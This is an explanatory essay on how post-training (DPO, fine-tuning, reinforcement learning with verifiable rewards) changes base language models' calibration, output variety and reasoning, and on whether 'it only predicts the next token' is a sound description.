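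They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of base and further-trained models. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the further-trained models were overconfident. One family of models could be compared stage by stage, because its developers had released a version for each stage. The base model and the version trained on example answers were better calibrated than the version that was then trained with DPO.

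The theory also predicts an exception to base models' good calibration when an answer depends on a long calculation. To correct its confidence, a model has to be able to tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, and a long calculation makes that hard. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were indeed poorly calibrated. They were underconfident on grade-school problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify.

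*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same Qwen3 model on identical data in three ways: with the next-token loss on correct answers, with reinforcement learning, and with DPO. The next-token loss produced well-calibrated confidence, even though the model had undergone reinforcement learning before the experiment. The decline in calibration is therefore at least partly reversible. But the next-token loss favours calibration only on the text it is applied to. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study, which found that instruction tuning and synthetic data are major causes of miscalibration.

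### Less variety

Further-trained models also tend to give similar responses when they answer the same prompt repeatedly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics and stories, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For the model that writes out its reasoning, they compared only the final answers.

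The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preferences (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

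The biggest drops in variety came from training on example answers, which still uses the next-token loss. This makes sense because the Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other language models, whose text is much less varied than the whole web's. A model that predicts their answers well would also write less varied text. The Instruct model started from the Think model's fine-tuned version and then learned from a broader set of examples, which restored some of the lost variety. In this case, a loss of variety shows that the model predicts its new source well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading, since it found that training on examples can move a model's variety up or down towards that of the examples.

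Preference training can reduce variety for a different reason. When β is small, the optimum formula assigns nearly all the probability to the responses with the highest rewards, however varied the training data.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming exercises. In creative writing, the trained models used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but their stories were more alike. A language model acting as judge still preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

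### Does further training teach mainly style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

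"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training. When people compared responses to 300 new prompts, they rated LIMA's as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model that had preference training in 65%. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of the 1,000 examples was a dialogue.

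Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did without the 1,000 examples as well. Their method, URIAL, prompts a base model with a description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. For the smaller Llama 2 model, the official chat version scored slightly higher than the base version with URIAL, 4.47 to 4.33.

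Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2's chat model with its base model. They had the chat model write responses and checked which token the base model ranked highest at each position, given the same preceding text. That token matched the chat model's choice 77.7% of the time. When the base model ranked the chat model's token low, that token was usually a word such as "However", "Thank" or "sorry".

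This count can understate the difference, because the base model was always continuing the chat model's text. Once a response to a harmful request begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", both models will continue with a refusal, and only the first few words will count as a disagreement. If the base model had written the response from the start, it might have begun with instructions for the harmful task. So changing a few tokens can decide the content of a whole response. Lin and colleagues also said that training may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

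*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 solved school mathematics problems. On new problems of that kind, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the LIMA model's 84% of the time and the mathematics model's less than 1% of the time. This is a problem for LIMA and URIAL, which both relied on ratings of this sort, because a chatty wrong answer can apparently be rated highly.

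Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

However, a model may need many examples before it reliably uses an ability it already has. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how much information must be added to a base model to reach a given score. They measured this as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score, given access to the model's weights. The program might contain a compressed prompt, a few training examples or a small set of changes to the weights.

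Without such a program, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That is roughly the length of a short paragraph, far too little to teach a model arithmetic and English, so the weights must already have contained most of what the task requires. This version of Olmo 3 predates mid-training, so the mathematics problems and instructions added at that stage can't explain the result.

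Higher scores required longer programs. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached its best score, 67.6%, only with a program of about 5 million bits, while the finished version reached its best score with almost no added information. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the researchers' best score was 58.4% with the base model and 82.8% with the finished one. That gap doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability, because there may be short programs that nobody has found. The finished models had also trained on data for these tests.

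On this evidence, the hypothesis is about right for an assistant's manner, which a few examples can produce, and for a fair level of skill on some tasks. It is a much less convincing description of the further training that developers now do. LIMA was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, whereas Olmo 3's Think model was fine-tuned on 2.3 million, then trained on about 200,000 preference pairs and with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

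### Several objectives in sequence

To explain an assistant's behaviour from its training objective, one must cite the next-token loss and the training text, along with the example answers, the reward, the strength of any penalty, and the order in which developers applied them. The explanation should cite the reward actually used in training, because a reward model that favours confident or agreeable answers will produce a confident or agreeable assistant, even if the developers wanted a helpful one.

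The earlier objective still helps explain what the model does, because the starting probabilities are a factor in the formula for the optimum. In the cipher example, the wrong answer "own" was about 28 times as probable as the right answer, "owl". With β at 0.5, preference training would have to give "owl" a reward about 1.7 higher than "own" to make the two equally likely. A smaller difference would reduce the bias towards likely text without removing it. This may be why GPT-4 still favoured likely answers after further training.

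When developers release a version of a model from every training stage, researchers can check which objective a habit comes from. If overconfidence first appears after DPO, we should look for an explanation in the preferences. If a model's stories become alike after it trains on example answers, we should look at who wrote those examples.

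## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

Further training raises a model's scores most in mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. If a model fails a problem before RL and solves it afterwards, it may have learned something new. Or it may already have been able to solve the problem but rarely did so, in which case the ability came from earlier training and RL only made it reliable.

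### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or runs the code written for a programming problem on test cases.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. The program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm turns the reward into an "advantage":

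advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are all the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

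### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The company DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on example answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt asked for a reasoning process followed by an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems.

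On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Using its most common answer to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. They increasingly included checks and alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

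R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, also using example answers and preference rewards. R1 was much better at following instructions, scoring 83.3 on one test to R1-Zero's 46.6, but only slightly better on the AIME competition, at 79.8%. RL alone was therefore enough for nearly all of the improvement on AIME.

RL may not have supplied the model's reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's training text contained many mathematical and programming solutions, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the base model learned from this text to produce plausible solutions, and that RL could then select and strengthen the good ones.

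### One attempt or many

To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers give it many attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, it will usually fail a single test, but its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

In practice, researchers draw a larger number of answers, m, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, give the usual formula:

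pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of m. For example, with one correct answer among four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Average accuracy and pass@k can rank two models in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| Model | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
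| Before RL | 2% | 2% | 2% | 87% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has also eliminated its rare successes on problem 2.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in a wide range of models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) to versions that had gone straight from next-token training to RL. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school problems to AIME. The base and trained models got the same prompt, which contained no examples.

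With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

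Yue and colleagues saw the same trend in programming and in problems that include pictures. Those comparisons started from models that had already been trained further after pretraining, so they show what RL added to those models, not what it would add to a base model.

They also checked whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, it assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability per token as its own more typical responses. This suggests that the base model could already produce those solutions, though two problems are a small sample. Raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its choices more random, didn't restore the lost coverage. None of the six RL algorithms they compared came close to using everything the base model could do. The trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's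 pass@256.

Distillation, unlike RL, expanded the set of problems the model could solve. DeepSeek had used the next-token loss to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by R1, and this version solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. This is probably because R1's solutions contained methods the smaller model didn't know, whereas RL trained it only on its own attempts, each scored as right or wrong.

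### Better answers without training

If RL mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* with "power sampling", which chooses whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, here 4. This favours answers to which the base model already gives a high probability.

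Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with "Factor", which has probability 0.4 and one possible continuation, or "Guess", which has probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The complete solutions then have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the first tokens, giving 0.4² = 0.16 for "Factor" and 0.6² = 0.36 for "Guess", so it starts with "Guess" 69% of the time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete solutions, giving 0.4² = 0.16 for "Factor" and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for "Guess". It starts with "Factor" 57% of the time because the most likely complete solution starts that way.

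Power sampling can't be done exactly, because it would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it by having the model write part of an answer, then rewrite everything after a randomly chosen point. The program keeps or rejects the new version depending on its probability under the base model. It repeats this ten times for each block of text and never checks whether the answer is right. On one benchmark, this method used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

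The table shows the percentage of problems solved by two base models. The RL versions had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
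| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code (HumanEval) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science (GPQA) | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came close to RL in mathematics and beat it in programming. For the first model, lowering the temperature alone produced about two-thirds of RL's improvement in mathematics, so a comparison with ordinary sampling overstates the benefit of both methods. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times faster than the original and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

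The evidence for this account is weaker on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On AIME, power sampling from the base model did not consistently beat ordinary sampling and was no better than always choosing the most likely token. On MATH-500 it helped, but recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's improvement across three base models. Zhang and colleagues measured this share relative to sampling at a fairly low temperature, which explains part of the difference from the earlier results.

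### Changing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices that made the RL model better than the base model. They ran both models on the same partial answer and let the base model continue it, except where the two models' top choices for the next token differed. At those positions, about 4% of the total, they inserted the RL model's token.

| Method, on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
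|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, first word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's favourite token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the RL model's token wherever they differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Base model with "Wait" forced at set places | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing one token in 25 recovered about 90% of the improvement. The borrowed tokens changed the text that followed them, and the base model's responses nearly doubled in length, to about that of the RL model's. The first word alone recovered a third of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite research that traces the opening "Alright" to Qwen3's training data, so the word may work like a prompt for a particular kind of text.

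The later choices mattered more, but a fixed rule failed to imitate them. RL models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but forcing the base model to write it at set places more than halved its accuracy. The base model was poor at choosing when to stop and check. Reflective words were only a small part of the difference, since most of the tokens borrowed from the RL model in a sample of successful responses were ordinary changes of wording.

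*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar proposal about reasoning models in general. It describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text, while a reasoning model's activations determine when to push it towards a certain kind of step. The push is a vector added to the base model's activations. The paper argues that if this hybrid matches the reasoning model's performance, the base model already had the reasoning skills and further training mostly taught it when to use them. However, the researchers fitted the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so the vectors may also carry some of that model's skill.

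RL may also do different things at different stages. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mainly taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to format its answers properly, and longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. The paper examined 29 school mathematics problems that the model got right after RL but had got wrong before it when always choosing its most likely token. The base model solved each of these problems within 64 attempts when its tokens were sampled at random.

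### Problems the starting model never solves

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle write any correct solution, and no number of failures can prove that it lacks an ability entirely. The useful question is whether RL can make a model often produce an answer that the base model practically never produces.

Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) can add abilities the base model lacked. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), two models made 1,024 attempts at each of 100 BoxNet problems, which involve planning how to move boxes to their targets, both before and after RL. The number of problems solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 for a Qwen model and from 16 to 30 for a Gemma model. On one problem, the Gemma model went from no successes to 749, a success rate of 73%. Its earlier rate was probably below 0.3%, because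 a model with that rate would fail all 1,024 attempts only about 5% of the time.

Gemma's average accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3% over the same training, because it lost more correct answers on problems it could already solve than it gained on new ones. This combination of wider coverage and lower accuracy is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The training was on mathematics, so Gemma's wider coverage of box-moving problems can't have come from practising them.

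In 2025, NVIDIA researchers argued for longer training with a method called Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL). NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* summarizes ProRL as showing that more training steps could expand the range of problems a model can solve by reasoning. After thousands of steps, however, progress stalled and performance sometimes began to fall.

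*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that after RL, the model solved more than ten additional problems in each of two programming sets, including some that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. A model is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by guessing, so this is good evidence of an improvement. But the starting model had already trained on example solutions, so the result is about what RL adds to a fine-tuned model.

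*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) extends such comparisons to agents that write and test software. After RL, the model passed some programming tasks that it had failed in every earlier attempt. For a set of questions about charts, though, the model had made only two earlier attempts at each question, which is too few to show what it could have done in hundreds.

### How training could reach beyond the samples

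GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the chance of a correct answer in a group of 16 is about 0.0016%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a minor obstacle by comparison. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1, a reward of 1 would multiply a correct answer's probability relative to a wrong one's by about 22,000, but only if training found that answer.

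Practice on easier problems can help a model learn to solve harder ones that it almost never solves at first. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes the model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that the base model didn't produce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, but it will solve two-step problems 9% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on these raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time.

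In this example, the base model could do every step but in practice could not produce the full solution. The result is consistent both with the claim that RL only sharpens existing skills and with the claim that it creates new ones. This is also why the choice of problems matters. A curriculum that moves from short problems to long ones can provide a training signal at each stage, as in the path-finding experiments where small models learned to look further ahead from a mixture of lengths.

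### Lucky guesses

Large values of k can exaggerate what a base model can do, because more attempts allow more lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. The base model could gain more from luck than an RL model because its answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. In school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 (leaving out an unclear case), and the RL model for 4 of 6. The base model was not relying on luck more than the RL model in these cases, although the AIME numbers are very small. Programming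 tests largely rule out lucky guesses, and the base and RL curves crossed there too.

Another limitation of pass@k is that it gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the other attempts. In the AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model produced a correct answer to 30% of the problems within 16 attempts, but its most common answer was right on only about 17%. The RL model's figures were 40% and 26%. Without a program to check the answers, people can't use much of a base model's hidden ability.

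### Familiar problems and random rewards

Some base models may also have seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination.

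Memorized solutions would be very probable under the base model, so power sampling would find them easily. This may partly explain why it did so well on MATH500 and so badly on AIME. Memorization can't explain all the evidence that base models catch up, because Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama.

Even training with random rewards, which contain no information about whether an answer is right, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards must have come from something already in the model. In the same research, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the benefit largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

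*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations for why random rewards can improve Qwen models. First, GRPO limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, which may favour habits the model already has, such as solving problems in the style of computer code. Second, the model may have memorized the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this idea, proposing that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Third, a strong model may improve for some other reason, since random rewards have also helped some non-Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that updates with random rewards mainly change how concentrated a model's output is.

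Memorized answers can't explain the gains in a later experiment that used random questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens, with rewards set by coin tosses. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, the result was sharply different. The instruction apparently led the model to write in a problem-solving style, and some of the random updates made that style more likely. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models showed the same pattern.

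A large improvement after RL is weak evidence that the model learned new reasoning, even if it had never seen the test. A convincing experiment needs fresh problems, many attempts by the starting model, and a control trained with random rewards.

### Reinforcement learning inside pre-training

Next-token prediction and RL are also more alike than they look. Wu and colleagues point out that the next-token loss can be written as a reward. The model draws one token and receives 1/p if it matches the text, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and zero otherwise. On average, it receives 10 in one draw out of ten when p is 0.1, and 2 in every other draw when p is 0.5. Training on this reward changes the weights, on average, exactly as training on the cross-entropy loss does.

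Once we write the loss as a reward, we can also vary that reward. In one study, researchers pretrained models from scratch with different versions of the reward, trained them further on text with more reasoning, and then applied RL in mathematics. They left out synthetic long reasoning so that any long reasoning would have to develop during RL. For a token with a probability of 0.5, one version raised the reward from 2 to about 2.3, which made the model more confident. Another lowered it to about 1.6, which left the model's probabilities more spread out.

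The more confident models did better after RL than the more varied ones, even though a more varied model explores more. Both kinds had similar perplexity at the end of pre-training, so a base model's loss on text doesn't determine how well it can do after RL.

Other researchers have applied RL to the pre-training text. In the approach that Wu and colleagues describe, the model writes out reasoning about what might come next, then predicts the next token and receives a reward if it is right. The text supplies the correct answer, as in ordinary pre-training, so no one has to collect problems with solutions. If the model skips the reasoning, the procedure becomes very close to ordinary next-token training. A model trained this way would still be trained to predict the next token, but RL would also have taught it to reason, so we could no longer assume that a base model had been trained without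 RL.

### Dividing the credit

The strongest systems of 2026, like o1-preview before them, have had a great deal of further training, so we can't credit their results to next-token prediction alone. That includes o1-preview's success in largely overcoming GPT-4's difficulty with rare tasks. But reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these results either, because it works on whatever the base model can already produce.

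DeepSeek published a comparison that separates the two stages for one model, whose single-attempt accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. The comparison doesn't show how many of those problems the base model could have solved in hundreds of attempts, or how much of the base model's ability came from solutions by OpenAI's models in its training text. RL at OpenAI may have helped those models produce the solutions, in which case DeepSeek's base model would have gained some of the benefits of that RL even though it was trained only to predict text.

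## Is "it only predicts the next token" a good explanation?

People say that DeepSeek's base model and the reasoning models DeepSeek built from it "only predict the next token". This combines three claims. The first is that the model takes some text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The second is that engineers trained the model by adjusting it until it predicted text well. The third, implied by "only", is that the first two are enough to explain what the model does.

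The claims about output and training are true of a base model, so any dispute must be about the word "only". For a chat assistant, the claim about training leaves out the later stages, and even the claim about output needs rewording.

### What does a chat assistant predict?

In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors, because learning to predict text was just the first step of their training. To show the difference, she gave the base version of GPT-2 the words "who was the president in 1880", and it continued the sentence with made-up political history instead of answering. One reader replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution, and that almost all of the information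 in the model comes from the base model.

The reader is right about the form of the output, since a program still draws one token at a time from the model's probabilities after preference training. But those probabilities no longer estimate how text continues, so "predict" is the wrong word for them. It is more accurate to say that the assistant assigns each token a probability of being chosen.

Piper goes too far when she attributes almost all of AI systems' intelligent behaviour to later training. URIAL made a base model into a passable assistant with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-2, her example, is a very weak base model, as she acknowledges. She also asks how an assistant could write surprising text on request if it could only produce the likeliest token. After such a request, a surprising sentence is the likely continuation, even though any particular one is improbable.

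### Shanahan and the word "really"

Critics of the reductive view often have in mind Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". He writes that, in an important sense, we have asked the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, and not who walked on the Moon. The same is true when it continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", or sends Frodo Baggins back to the Shire. Readers see a fact, a nursery rhyme and a piece of fiction, but the "bare-bones" model, meaning the network without the program around it, does the same thing in each case.

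Shanahan then asks whether a model that can solve unfamiliar reasoning problems must be doing more than "just" predicting tokens. He replies that, as a matter of engineering, the model does predict tokens, and he finds it remarkable that this is enough to solve such problems. He rejects the idea that the model pastes together fragments of its training text. For example, if a prompt pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", then ends with "crick, crack", the likely continuation is "cruck". The model can produce this word if it has learned to complete patterns in general.

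Describing a task as prediction specifies what counts as a good answer, but doesn't explain how the model finds one. Predicting the digits likely to follow "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" is as hard as finding the factors. Similarly, Shanahan writes that we could fully trust a logical argument a language model produces by itself only if we reverse-engineered the model and found a mechanism that follows the logical structure of the problem. He leaves open whether such a mechanism exists.

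Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) wrote that readers had wrongly taken him for a reductionist. He said he had been asking when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief", not using "really" and "just" to make metaphysical claims. He also wished he had written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. He had made part of this clarification before the criticism, in a footnote to the original paper saying that "really" did not refer to a metaphysical fact.

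The 2022 paper also discusses preference training, using an invented politician named Boris Frump. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or a crude insult. If the raters' instructions favour neutral answers, the trained model will write something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan says we are now asking a slightly different question, namely which words that raters would approve of are most likely to come next. He suggests thinking of the trained model as a base model whose corpus included many texts by raters and users.

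If the corpus can be imaginary, the claim about prediction is almost impossible to refute, because any system that outputs token probabilities perfectly predicts the text it would itself generate. To explain the neutral answer about Frump, we have to mention the raters' instructions.

Shanahan adds a thought experiment in which an astronomical number of raters train a model from scratch. The model starts by producing random tokens, and the raters reward any fragment that makes sense. After an immense time, the model would have abilities comparable to those of an ordinary language model. He concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was produced. If he is right, we have a reason to study the trained network as well as its objective.

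### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, treat Shanahan's sentences as a clear statement of the view they oppose. They first ask why a reductionist should stop at tokens instead of saying that a language model only multiplies numbers. They answer that engineers optimized those numbers for predicting tokens, so "next-token predictor" is a better description than "number cruncher". But the same reasoning may support descriptions above the level of tokens.

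They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner. When children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, so it became a toy. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but as far as Grzankowski and colleagues can tell, the company hasn't changed the basic formula to make it lubricate better. They conclude that it is still only a water displacer, because a new use gives a thing a new function only if someone also develops the thing for that use.

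By this test, chat assistants are like Play-Doh, because developers trained them further to answer questions and give advice. But the argument doesn't apply to a base model trained only on ordinary text. Such a model is like WD-40, because its developers optimized it only for prediction, even if people use it to answer questions. Many recent base models fall in between, because their developers chose the mid-training data with uses like question answering in mind.

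Even where the argument works, it attributes a second function to the model without explaining how the model performs either one. WD-40 loosens a rusty bolt whatever its official function is, and we would study its ingredients to find out why.

### Baseball, baking and genes

The second argument from Grzankowski and colleagues is about explanation, so it also applies to base models. They imagine one language model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. The baseball model can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. "It predicts the next token" is true of both models, so it can't explain the difference between them.

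A defender of the reductive view can easily reply that the two models learned from different texts, and that an explanation from the objective should mention the text as well as the loss. This accounts for the difference in subject, but models can differ even when the loss and the text are the same. The research on emergent abilities found that models that differ only in their random seed may or may not learn a given task. The loss and the text also give us no particular reason to expect GPT-2 to have trouble copying from long lists.

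Grzankowski and colleagues compare the reductive view with the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only units that natural selection acts on. Dennett was one of its best-known supporters. This view has trouble with genetic elements that spread by making extra copies of themselves, even when this disrupts the rest of the genome. To understand them, biologists must consider selection on whole genomes as well as on single genes. Grzankowski and colleagues also cite the biologist and philosopher David Hull, who distinguished replicators, which are copied, from interactors, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators succeed.

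They claim that the similarity between training and natural selection is more than superficial. In simple reinforcement learning, a response gains weight each time it succeeds. If we read the weights as shares of a population, the same rule describes natural selection. Next-token training is closer to this than it seems, because its loss can also be written as a reward, even though the text supplies the correct token.

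However, the biological case against the gene's-eye view depends partly on conflict between levels, and a base model has no such conflict. One loss trains the whole network, and tokens do not spread at the network's expense. A more modest point still applies. We can know how something is assembled without knowing how it is organized. For example, the fact that a program adds tokens to a couplet one at a time doesn't show whether the model already represents the rhyme.

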